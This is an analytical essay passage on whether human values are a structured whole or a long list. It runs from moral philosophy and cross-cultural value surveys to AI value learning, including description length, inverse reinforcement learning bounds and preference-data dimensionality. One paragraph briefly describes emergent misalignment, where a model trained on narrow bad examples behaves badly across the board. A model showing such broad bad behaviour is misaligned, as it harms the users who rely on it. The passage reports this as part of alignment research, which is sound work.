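Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, is the best-known critic of the belief that all good things fit together. He thought liberty, equality, justice and mercy are equally ultimate, and that people often have to give up some of one to get more of another. He remarked that freedom for the wolves has often meant death for the sheep. He would say that Dworkin's account of the fair tax hides a loss, because the taxpayer has given up some liberty, perhaps for a very good reason.

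Berlin denied both that there is a master value and that all values are compatible, but he did not deny that values are related. Conflict is one way they can be related, since someone who knows that unlimited liberty for the strong harms the weak has learned something about both liberty and equality. Berlin also thought that the number of human values is finite (perhaps 74, or 122) and that people can use their imagination to understand the values of societies very unlike their own. Someone who can understand the values of Homer's heroes without sharing them must be drawing on something they have in common with those heroes.

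The moral philosopher W. D. Ross comes closer to premise 2. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, distribute good things justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each always counts for something but another can outweigh it. For example, a person may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to help someone injured in the street. Ross thought that each duty is self-evident to a mature mind, so none has to be justified by the others.

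People can't infer that they should return favours from knowing that they should keep promises. But Ross suggested that the duties of justice, beneficence and self-improvement all fall under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which would reduce the seven duties to five. He also compared learning a duty to learning arithmetic. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four, sees the same with balls, and then grasps that two and two always make four. Similarly, people see that keeping one promise is right, then another, and eventually grasp the general duty. If people learn duties this way, a mind without gratitude could not deduce it from the other six, but it might still learn it by thinking about cases in which one person has done another a favour.

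Ross offered no general formula for deciding which duty takes priority when two conflict. Even if his list of seven duties were complete, a mind that received only the list would know what counts in favour of an act, but often not what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross appears to be a generalist about basic duties and a particularist about overall duty. Generalists think that principles are the best way to understand morality, and particularists deny this.

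### Whether cruelty has a shape

A list of values is useful only if the learner understands its entries. A learner who doesn't know what "cruelty" means can't use the entry "avoid cruelty" unless someone explains it in words that don't presuppose the concept. "Causing pain" is not an adequate explanation, because a dentist causes pain without being cruel, and a mother who refuses to speak to her son for a week may be cruel without touching him.

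John McDowell, whose 1981 paper began this debate, and Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, doubt that any such explanation exists. They suspect that what unites all cruel acts can't be described without value words. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. Its defenders can agree that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally. McDowell argues that this leaves open whether anyone could pick out all the cruel acts as a group in non-moral terms.

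*Debunking Moral Generalism* (Sukristiono, 2025) retells McDowell's example of an outsider who doesn't share a community's moral outlook but has noticed that its members call acts right when they have two particular features. He uses the word "right" correctly until he meets an act with both features and two others that make it wrong. He then misjudges the act, or judges it correctly only by luck, because he never understood why the first two features mattered.

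Dancy adds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one setting and against it in another, a view known as holism about reasons. For example, a remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, and may be a better reason than usual at a gloomy party, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would humiliate someone. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept a radical form of this holism.

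Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way that descriptive information changes moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we change them back. Sukristiono reconstructs their argument against shapelessness in eight steps, which shorten to these:

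1. Situations that are alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally.
2. Each complete non-moral description therefore has a fixed moral verdict.
3. Either these verdicts follow a pattern in the non-moral facts, or they are random.
4. People learn a word like "right" from a finite number of cases and go on to apply it correctly to new ones.
5. Finite learners could not do this if the verdicts were random.
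6. The verdicts therefore follow a pattern.

Particularists generally accept 1, 2 and 4. Dancy points out that the descriptions in 2 are useless as moral principles. Each would include every non-moral detail of a situation, so it would probably never apply twice and nobody could learn it.

The main particularist replies concern 3 and 5. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, begins with Wittgenstein's example of games. Chess resembles some card games and tennis resembles other ball games, but there may be no feature that all games share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games could still share an either-or feature, such as having at least one of three properties. Tsu replies that nobody has produced a convincing list of this kind even for games, and that it would be hard to explain how anyone learned an enormously long one. An either-or feature might also explain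 little. For example, "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and "being jadeite or nephrite" is true of all jade but doesn't explain why people group the two together.

There are other accounts of how people learn words. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they learned typical examples rather than one feature that all birds share. The philosopher John Horty thinks people learn rules of thumb with exceptions. For example, they assume that a bird flies until they hear that it is a penguin. McDowell thinks learners rely on a shared sense of what matters. Tsu gives an example from China, where people may see filial piety in a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice everything they have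 in common without seeing why anyone calls them pious.

These replies succeed against a strong version of 3, which says that without one shared feature there is only chaos. They are less effective against a weaker version. Typical examples and rules of thumb are patterns too, even if they are imprecise, and Tsu himself says that right acts could lack a common feature and still have some order. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* also finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, only arguments that it might be true. Väyrynen adds that many words unrelated to value, such as "pain" and "belief", may be shapeless too, so shapelessness would not make values unusually mysterious.

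The debate about how value words relate to plain facts doesn't settle whether one value can be inferred from another, but it matters to anyone who wants to write values down as a list. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, it should be possible to learn what cruelty is from enough cases, perhaps without knowing much about justice or beauty. That leaves room for premise 2, since each value could have its own pattern. If McDowell is right, nobody can spell out what cruelty is to a complete outsider, and people learn the word as part of a whole outlook that also includes forgiveness, insult and humour. That counts against premise 2, but it also means that a bare list would be useless to a mind without the outlook. On either view, a learner can work out new cases from old ones, which is impossible with the digits of a phone number.

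### Wholes and their parts

So far, values have counted as connected when one helps explain, justify or complete another. Moore's *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), describes a different kind of connection, which concerns how much things are worth. He argues that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He calls such wholes organic, and later writers call them organic unities.

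Moore's example is the experience of beauty. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value. Awareness isn't worth much by itself either, since people are aware of many dull things. But awareness of a beautiful object is very good, far better than the sum of the two parts. A whole can also be worse than the sum of its parts, and Moore thinks that things that are neither good nor bad may together make something very good or very bad.

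Moore distinguishes a part of a good thing from a means to it. Someone might need a train to see a painting in Florence, but they would lose nothing of value if a miracle put them in front of it instead. The painting is part of the good thing, which is seeing it. But Moore holds that a part gains no value of its own by belonging to the whole. He also rejects the idea, which he blames on Hegel's influence, that a part has no meaning without its whole. An arm needs its body to stay alive, yet anyone can think about the arm without thinking about the rest of the body.

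The parts of one of Moore's wholes can be understood separately, even though most of their worth may depend on their being combined. Suppose that an unseen painting is worth 1, that awareness of a blank wall is worth 1, and that seeing the painting is worth 100. A future that loses either the paintings or the people to look at them keeps 1 out of 100. The two values are connected, but the connection doesn't help anyone recover the missing part. Someone who knew only what each part was worth alone would expect a total of 2, and would have to learn about the extra 98 separately. Ten goods form 45 pairs, and the worth of any pair might differ from the sum of its parts in this way.

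Yudkowsky's fear of a future without boredom has the same form. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) asks how the value of a life relates to the value of its days, and says the simplest answer is that a life is worth the sum of its days. On that view, a life that repeated one excellent day 20,000 times would be worth 20,000 excellent days. Most people would think it worth much less, because a good life needs variety. But variety would add little to a life of miserable days.

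Some philosophers reject Moore's principle. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it and examines Moore's method of judging things in isolation. A critic might say that only the enjoyment of beauty was ever good, not the painting or the awareness of it, so there is no puzzle about how the whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. But a future without paintings would still lose that enjoyment, so leaving something out is dangerous whether or not Moore was right about where the value lies.

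It also does not follow that every omission is a disaster. Moore notes that some parts of a picture may be essential to its value. Removing the face from a portrait ruins it, but removing a strip of dark background may leave it nearly as good as before. His principle is compatible with either result. Estimating how much a future would lose requires knowing how its goods combine, which numerical models of values that depend on each other try to represent.

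## What surveys show about the structure of values

For decades, psychologists have used questionnaires to test whether knowing what someone cares about most helps predict what else they care about. It would not if human values were a random assortment. Much of the evidence comes from research on the theory of basic values developed by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

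Earlier psychologists mostly wrote lists, as Frankena did. Milton Rokeach's list from the 1970s has 18 goals in life and 18 ways of behaving. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky started from that list and looked for relations between its entries. They traced all values to the needs of the body, of dealing with other people, and of keeping a society going.

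### Ten values on a circle

In 1992, Schwartz named ten values and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one action can serve both. Someone who takes up paragliding, for example, gets both excitement and pleasure. Values on opposite sides usually call for conflicting actions, so the paraglider also gives up some security.

| Value | What it is about | Parts in the later version |
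|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought, action |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal, societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking norms | Interpersonal, rules |
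| Tradition | Keeping cultural and religious customs | |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, tolerance, nature |

The rows follow the order of the circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. Schwartz also sorts the values into four groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism is on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement.

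In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues expanded the list from ten values to nineteen by dividing six of the original values and adding humility and face (the wish to avoid humiliation). Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which people can draw as many boundaries as they find useful.

To recover the circle from people's answers, researchers give them 57 short portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. One portrait might describe a man who thinks it important not to upset others. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers average the three ratings for each value and usually subtract the respondent's average over all 57, since some people give high ratings to everything. Then they calculate the correlation for each of the 171 pairs of values. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people who rate one value highly tend to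 rate the other highly too. Finally, they use a computer technique called multidimensional scaling to place the values on a flat map, with more highly correlated values closer together. The same technique could produce a rough map of France from a table of distances between its towns.

### How often the circle appears

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. When they pooled the groups with equal weight, the nineteen values fell around a circle in exactly the predicted order. Nineteen points can be arranged around a circle in about three million billion different orders, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. But the prediction had changed since the 1992 circle, with benevolence replacing universalism next to self-direction. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, an earlier study of 6,059 people in ten countries by Schwartz,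 Demirutku and colleagues, had only "largely" supported the order expected at the time.

Individual groups matched less well than the pooled data. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the pooled map along its two dimensions. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension. On the second, 40 matched and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly failed to match. Most samples were made up of people who were easy to recruit, and in many the average age was in the low twenties.

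Multidimensional scaling also tends to produce a ring even when the data don't have a circular structure. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, used a stricter test of whether correlations fall steadily as values get further apart around the circle. They collected 318 correlation tables from 65 countries, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them into eight clusters of similar tables. The circle fitted well in three clusters, which contained 151 of the tables. It clearly failed in two, where openness and self-enhancement grouped together on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. One of those two clusters came mostly from Eastern Europe. The remaining three clusters gave mixed results.

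Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, found the same two-sided pattern in data from 104 countries. In most of them, people differ mainly in whether they put social or personal concerns first. Neighbouring values on the circle correlate more highly than distant ones, but the correlation can still be negative, as it tends to be for openness and self-transcendence. The links between neighbouring blocs were weaker in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that prosperity lets people pursue more kinds of goals, which would make a person's priorities harder to predict from one another.

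A large Chinese replication supports the broad layout but not all of the details. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The four blocs were in the expected positions relative to one another. But dependability appeared between self-enhancement and conservation, opposite caring, although both are parts of benevolence. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see being trustworthy both as a duty and as a condition of success. The map for people in their fifties did not match the overall one, though only 91 people were in that group. A learner relying on the standard circle could easily misjudge how much a Chinese person who values caring highly also values dependability.

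All these maps compare people with one another, while Schwartz's explanation is about conflicts within one person. Rudnev and colleagues cite two studies that looked for the circle in individuals. One found a good fit for more than 70% of European respondents, and the other found it in almost everyone in several British, American and Iranian samples.

### From benevolence to power

Benevolence and power are on opposite sides of the circle, so a person's rating of one should help to predict their rating of the other. The correlation between the blocs they belong to, self-transcendence and self-enhancement, gives an idea of how much. It is −0.61 in *The psychology of romantic relationships*, a study of what people look for in a partner. The square of the correlation, about 37%, is the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. Someone who guesses a stranger's self-enhancement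 score from their self-transcendence score will typically be off by about four-fifths as much as someone who guesses the average every time.

Steinmetz and colleagues found much weaker links. In the three clusters that fitted the circle well, the lowest correlations between opposite points ranged from −0.20 to 0.04, and even −0.20 leaves 96% of the variance unexplained. They suspect that the correlations understate the conflict because some people rate everything highly. Subtracting each person's average corrects for this, but it also makes each person's scores sum to zero, so a high score for one value forces others down. With four equally variable scores, the average correlation must then be −1/3, even if the values are unrelated.

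Someone guessing a person's values can also use what most people want. In a typical group of the 49, respondents rate caring for those close to them 0.8 points above their own average and dominance over others 1.4 points below it. Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of power ranked last in every age group. A mind with no information about power could therefore learn from other people's ratings that power usually matters less than kindness. But it would be learning from more examples of human values, not deriving one value from another.

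Even a very strong correlation would not show that such a derivation is possible, because it shows only which priorities go together in people who already understand all ten values. If keen gardeners also tended to be keen birdwatchers, someone who knew only about gardening still couldn't work out what birdwatching is.

Correlations also depend on differences between people. If everyone held a value equally strongly, it would correlate with nothing, and a survey could not detect its connections. The wish not to live the same day forever may be such a value. The nearest value in the questionnaire is stimulation, which ranks thirteenth of the nineteen in a typical group. That ranking reflects how much people want more excitement in lives that already contain some variety, and people who rank stimulation low may still dread a future with no variety at all.

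People can also appeal to the same value and disagree about what it requires. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region. One person defends it because it brings jobs to the community, and another opposes it because pollution harms the community. Tzeng and Dignum consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point for building values into AI, but warn that it may oversimplify values or exaggerate how universal they are.

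Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also consider single words such as "freedom" uninformative. They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what matters in a situation such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. One answer was to help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. Participants then judged which of two answers was wiser in that situation. These judgements connect values more directly than correlations do, because participants compare the values themselves.

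### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, originally proposed that evolution prepared people to respond to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In this account, each began as a response to a different problem. Care came from the need to protect children, for instance, and purity from the need to avoid disease. The theory is closer to a list than Schwartz's circle is, because it doesn't place the foundations in any order. But in the United States, people who rate one of loyalty, authority and purity highly tend to rate the other two highly as well, and conservatives give all three more weight than liberals do.

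The five foundations have a weaker record across cultures than the circle. In 2020, Iurino and Saucier tested a short form of the questionnaire in 27 countries and could not confirm the five-part structure across them. In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a new questionnaire based on 25 populations. It has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions).

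Schwartz could expand his list from ten values to nineteen without giving up his main claim, because he never thought the circle of values had fixed boundaries. That flexibility also makes his theory harder to refute. Still, researchers have tested it more than moral foundations theory. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of the measures used in such research, counts 34 articles on Schwartz's theory and 10 on moral foundations. The two schemes produce such different lists that the number of human values seems to depend partly on the researcher.

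### Inconsistent choices

Both schemes assume that people have fairly settled priorities, but experiments on choice give some reason for doubt. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some students chose the larger prize whenever they compared neighbouring gambles, but chose the better odds when they compared the first with the last. Such preferences are called intransitive, and no value function can represent them, because it would have to give the first gamble a higher number than itself.

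Tversky had selected eight of his eighteen volunteers because they seemed likely to choose in this way. In 2011, Regenwetter and colleagues argued that most data of this kind fit preferences that are consistent at any one moment but vary between moments. If so, a value function could still describe a person's preferences at each moment, but anyone who wanted to copy it would have to decide which moment to copy.

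Preference reversals are better established. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose between a likely small win and an unlikely larger one. A typical pair offers a 35 in 36 chance of $4 or an 11 in 36 chance of $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people choose the safer bet but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show in 1979 that flaws in the experiments explained the result, but found the same reversals.

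These experiments provide little evidence about people's most important values, because someone can be confused about the price of a bet and still be quite certain that cruelty is wrong. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks from AI, goes much further than the experiments do in *AI Alignment Problem: "Human Values" Don't Actually Exist* (2019). He argues that values are useful descriptions of people rather than real objects in their minds, and that they predict behaviour badly.

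The surveys are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. If people made up their ratings on the spot, the values would not fall into a similar order in Iceland and Vietnam. Turchin could reply that this pattern is in how people describe themselves, which may differ from what motivates them.

If he is right, people have no fixed set of values for a learner to complete or a copy to preserve in every detail, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Someone who chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one has ranked them in both orders. A copy that settled on one order would differ from that person, but it would be hard to call the difference a mistake.

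## How much information has to be transmitted

Premise 3 of the exact-copy argument, length, is that the full description of human values is long. How long depends on what the receiver already knows. A zookeeper can tell a colleague what has escaped with one word, "elephant". For a visitor who had never been to Earth, the zookeeper would have to explain animals, legs, skin and breathing before describing the trunk.

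Mathematicians write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x with the help of y. Here x is human values and y is all the information the receiver already has. The exact-copy argument works only if K(x | y) is large for the AI systems that people will build, and those systems will already have information about Earth. But even a small shortfall matters, because each missing bit doubles the number of equally likely candidates for x. A message that is ten bits too short leaves 1,024 of them.

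*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates something close to K(x | y) for language models by measuring the length of the shortest program that uses an existing model to reach a given level of performance on a task. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. In some cases, a pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, needed just a few kilobytes to perform well. In others it needed megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training (the further training that turns such a model into an assistant) less than one kilobyte was enough. A kilobyte is about 170 words of plain text. None of these tasks tests values, but all three would take a lot of explaining to a receiver that had no knowledge of language.

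### Genomes, brains and language models

One way to estimate how much information human values require is to measure something that contains them, such as the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so takes two bits, which makes the whole genome about 775 megabytes. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of this, or roughly 80 megabytes. Many of the preserved genes that are active in the brain also help to run other organs, so the instructions specific to the brain must take up less than those 80 megabytes.

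| Object | Approximate size | What the size limits |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 775 megabytes | Everything people inherit through their genes |
| Part of the genome that selection preserves | 80 megabytes | The inherited instructions that make a difference to the body or brain |
| Language model with 8 billion weights | 8 gigabytes | Everything the model has learned, including how it judges moral cases |
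| Connections in an adult brain | Tens of terabytes | Everything a person has learned, including their values |

The figure for the brain assumes about 100 trillion connections and a few bits for each. It is a very loose upper limit, since a brain also stores much besides values, such as song lyrics. The figure for the language model assumes one byte for each weight, a number adjusted during training. If such a model judges moral cases about as well as an ordinary person, 8 gigabytes is enough to transmit those judgements to a receiver that can run the model but has no other information. But this covers only the kinds of cases that people have put to the model. An agent under strong optimisation pressure would consider many states of the world that nobody has asked about.

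Computers copy 8-gigabyte files every day without error, so length alone is not much of an obstacle to transmitting human values. But nobody has a file of human values to send, so developers have to get a system to learn them from examples. In that case, a longer description usually means the system has more to learn.

*Thou Art Godshatter* traces human drives to natural selection, which works through genes, so the genome might seem to set the tightest useful upper limit on how much information has to be transmitted. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth draws a more careful conclusion in *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*. He argues that the genome has room for only tens or hundreds of inborn generators of values, each about as complex as a rough face detector. When a viewer asked whether this contradicts complexity of value, the reply was that the question needed a whole essay,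 or several.

The genome's small size does not have to mean that human values contain little information, because people also draw their values from experience, as shard theory holds. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and store as webs of association. The size of the genome therefore limits only how much information the inborn part of human values can contain.

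However, an AI that has read much of what people have written has already received a large part of that experience. The description doesn't have to explain weddings, funerals or playgrounds, so experience adds much less to its length than it would for a stranger to Earth.

### Ten dimensions or a thousand

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI can learn human values only because evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels. If so, a handful of numbers might be enough to describe what drives a person's choices. The post treats the inconsistency of human values as evidence for this view, since one would expect inconsistency if many concerns had to share a few channels. The writer spent a few hours on the question and was confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

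The numbers come from a theorem about learning by watching an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from pedestrians and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, but would struggle to say exactly how much each of these counts. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features like these, with unknown weights. They prove that a learner will probably do almost as well as the expert if it sees enough demonstrations:

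m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k / δ)

- m is the number of demonstrations.
- k is the number of features.
- ε is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.
- γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A γ of 0.9 looks about 10 steps ahead, and a γ of 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead.

The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 and compares 10 dimensions of value with 1,000. The formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

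| Discount factor γ | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

With 1,000 dimensions, the learner needs about 177 times as many demonstrations, which the post rounds to 200. It concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of demonstrations but doesn't show that fewer would fail. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng used 64 features and a γ of 0.99. With those settings and the post's values for ε and δ, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but they tested the method with 1 to 100,000.

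The post's ε of 0.1 is also a stricter tolerance than the 10% it describes. ε is an amount of total reward, which can reach 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so 0.1 is 1% or 0.1% of the largest possible total. A tolerance of 10% of that total would take about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 dimensions and 2.1 million for 1,000, whatever the discount factor. The ratio remains 177, so the number of dimensions still matters a great deal.

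For premise 3, the more important limit is that the learner already has the features. It can already identify a collision and has to learn only how bad one is compared with driving slowly. At 16 bits each, ten weights take up 20 bytes and a thousand take up 2,000 bytes. Both messages are tiny, but a receiver that lacked the features couldn't interpret them.

The post's readers argued about this. One cited emergent misalignment as further evidence for few dimensions. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can follow when developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers can often control it with one or a few directions in the model's internal state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Moving along a direction changes all of these numbers in fixed proportions. The reader reasoned that if one direction can control so much behaviour, the model's understanding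 of morality must take up very little space.

Another reader replied that the direction works only because the model has already learned the concept of goodness. The model probably has a direction for elephants too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. The first reader largely accepted this and looked for the concept in the model's weights instead. Nobody knows what share of the weights the concept uses, but since some of these models have only 8 billion weights, a decent approximation must fit into 8 gigabytes.

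The number of dimensions determines how much a developer still has to specify if the system already has the concepts. It doesn't measure how much information it would take to describe the concepts themselves.

The idea that a genetic bottleneck keeps values simple also drew the objection that simple rewards can produce complex values. The complexity that experience adds would have to be transmitted too, unless the receiver had unlimited computing power and could simulate everything that followed starting from the laws of physics, which take little space to state.

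### Preference data with few components

The first reader also guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in how people rate actions. The usual way to test such a guess is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of measurements varies most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. For measurements of children's hands, feet and arms, the first component would be roughly the child's size.

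Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied this method to 550,000 pairs of chatbot responses in which a person or another AI had marked the better one. They used a model to turn each response into a list of numbers (2,048 for the smaller model), then subtracted the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. The first component alone picked the better response 73.5% of the time on a standard test, about as often as a scoring rule they trained in the usual way. Adding more components improved the results up to about 100.

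A few components can also adapt to a new kind of preference, such as a taste for humour. With five examples of each kind, a mixture of 100 components averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for the single scoring rule. But 100 random directions reached 85% in the same test, so much of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from. The result is only weak evidence that preferences lie along a few special directions.

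In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) measured how much of the variation between options a short list of dimensions captures. They had a language model give reasons for choosing each option in moral dilemmas and other decisions, then group the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy. These dimensions captured about 14–17% of the variation for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot responses. Their comparison with principal component analysis implies that even the best possible list of the same length would have captured less than half of the variation.

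Much of the variation in how a model represents the options may have nothing to do with anyone's values. Two dilemmas can differ in length, setting and wording even when the same things are at stake. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the named dimensions predicted new choices better than random ones did. A short list of dimensions can therefore help predict choices while leaving out most of the variation.

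The lowest count is four components, from *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025). Chaudhury used 80 pairs of better and worse answers to compare a small language model with a version of it that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Copying the internal activity of one layer from the trained model into the original made the original favour the better answers, and a simplified copy with only four components had almost exactly the same effect. The paper gives these components' share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another, and the bottleneck post quotes only the lower figure. Either way, the experiment shows how little has to change to make one model choose more like another, while everything the original model already knew about helpful and harmful answers stays in place.

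People's tastes are a clearer example of a short message to a well-informed receiver. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) used ten datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. His model describes each person with four numbers, which it can estimate from 10 to 20 of their judgements. For the attractiveness of faces, predictions based on the average person's taste had a correlation of 0.59 with actual ratings, and the model raised this to 0.62. The improvement for artworks was about three times as large. People who judged faces mostly differed in how much weight they gave to the same features, but 28% of those who rated artworks had the opposite preference from the majority between abstract and figurative works.

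Four numbers are enough to improve the prediction because the model has already learned from thousands of other people how faces and paintings vary. It takes a lot of information to describe the first person's taste, but very little more to describe the next person's. If moral values work the same way, which Higashi did not test, most of the information needed to describe a person's values is about what people have in common.

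### Concepts that a learner might form anyway

An AI might not need anyone to send it the common part either. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners will end up with many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, a physicist from another planet who wanted to predict where a football will land would, like us, find it useful to know the ball's position, speed and spin, but not the motion of each molecule of leather.

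Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* considers whether a system that learns only to predict the world would come to represent human values. If it did, developers could let it learn from raw data first and then use much less training to specify which of its concepts it should act on. He begins with an ideal predictor that models the world at the level of physics. Such a predictor could foresee that a crowd was about to cheer without having any concept of joy. A real system can't follow every particle, so concepts like joy and kindness would be more useful to it for predicting what people will do next.

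The way children learn words is some evidence for the hypothesis. A toddler learns the word "dog" from a handful of examples, although an enormous number of other categories would fit those examples equally well, so the toddler must already have been inclined to group dogs together. But all toddlers have human brains, so this doesn't show that a very different mind would group things in the same way. Language models also use words such as "kindness" much as people do, but they learned from human writing, so they could have copied the concept rather than formed it independently.

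Image recognition provides some evidence on the other side. A program that identifies animals almost perfectly may change its answer after an alteration to the picture that no person can see, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns people don't use. Single results are hard to interpret in either direction. In *E G Blee Goldman's Shortform*, Blee Goldman asked what a newly published paper meant for the idea that AI systems might have completely alien concepts. The reply was that the paper technically made the natural abstraction hypothesis more probable, but that in practice it was right to think "it's probably irrelevant". The best test would be a learner that had never encountered human concepts, which rules out any language model trained on human text.

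Values may also be a harder case than footballs. If McDowell is right that cruel acts have nothing in common that an outsider could describe, a learner might predict a great deal about people without forming the concept of cruelty. And a learner with the right concept will also have others very close to it, because predicting human behaviour well requires distinguishing being kind from seeming kind. Choosing between those two takes one bit, but getting that bit wrong could do more harm than many mistakes in a longer description.

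### Why behaviour is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to infer what a person wants, although the formula for learning from demonstrations suggests that a learner with the right concepts needs only enough data. The paper describes a person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce a policy π = p(R), a complete rule for what the person does in every situation, and an observer can see only π.

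For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores R and follows π anyway. Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night, switches it off in the morning and sleeps until eight. Several accounts fit everything she does:

- She wants to get up early but is bad at doing it.
- She wants nothing at all and acts out of habit.
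- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Watching a person for longer wouldn't help a learner work out her values, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. A learner that picked the wrong account of her values could do her a great deal of harm. They show that whatever a learner does, it can't rule out doing at least half as much harm as the worst possible mistake would.

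Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but that fails here. Any complete account of the woman's behaviour contains enough information to work out π, so it can't be much shorter than π itself. The last three accounts add only a few lines of code to π, so they are about as short as an account can be. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account from its mirror image, in which all her preferences are reversed and her planner reverses them back.

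The sensible account is probably longer, because it also has to specify how far each action falls short of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of what those people really wanted would have to include how large the effect was for each person and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their argument with examples and leave it as a conjecture.

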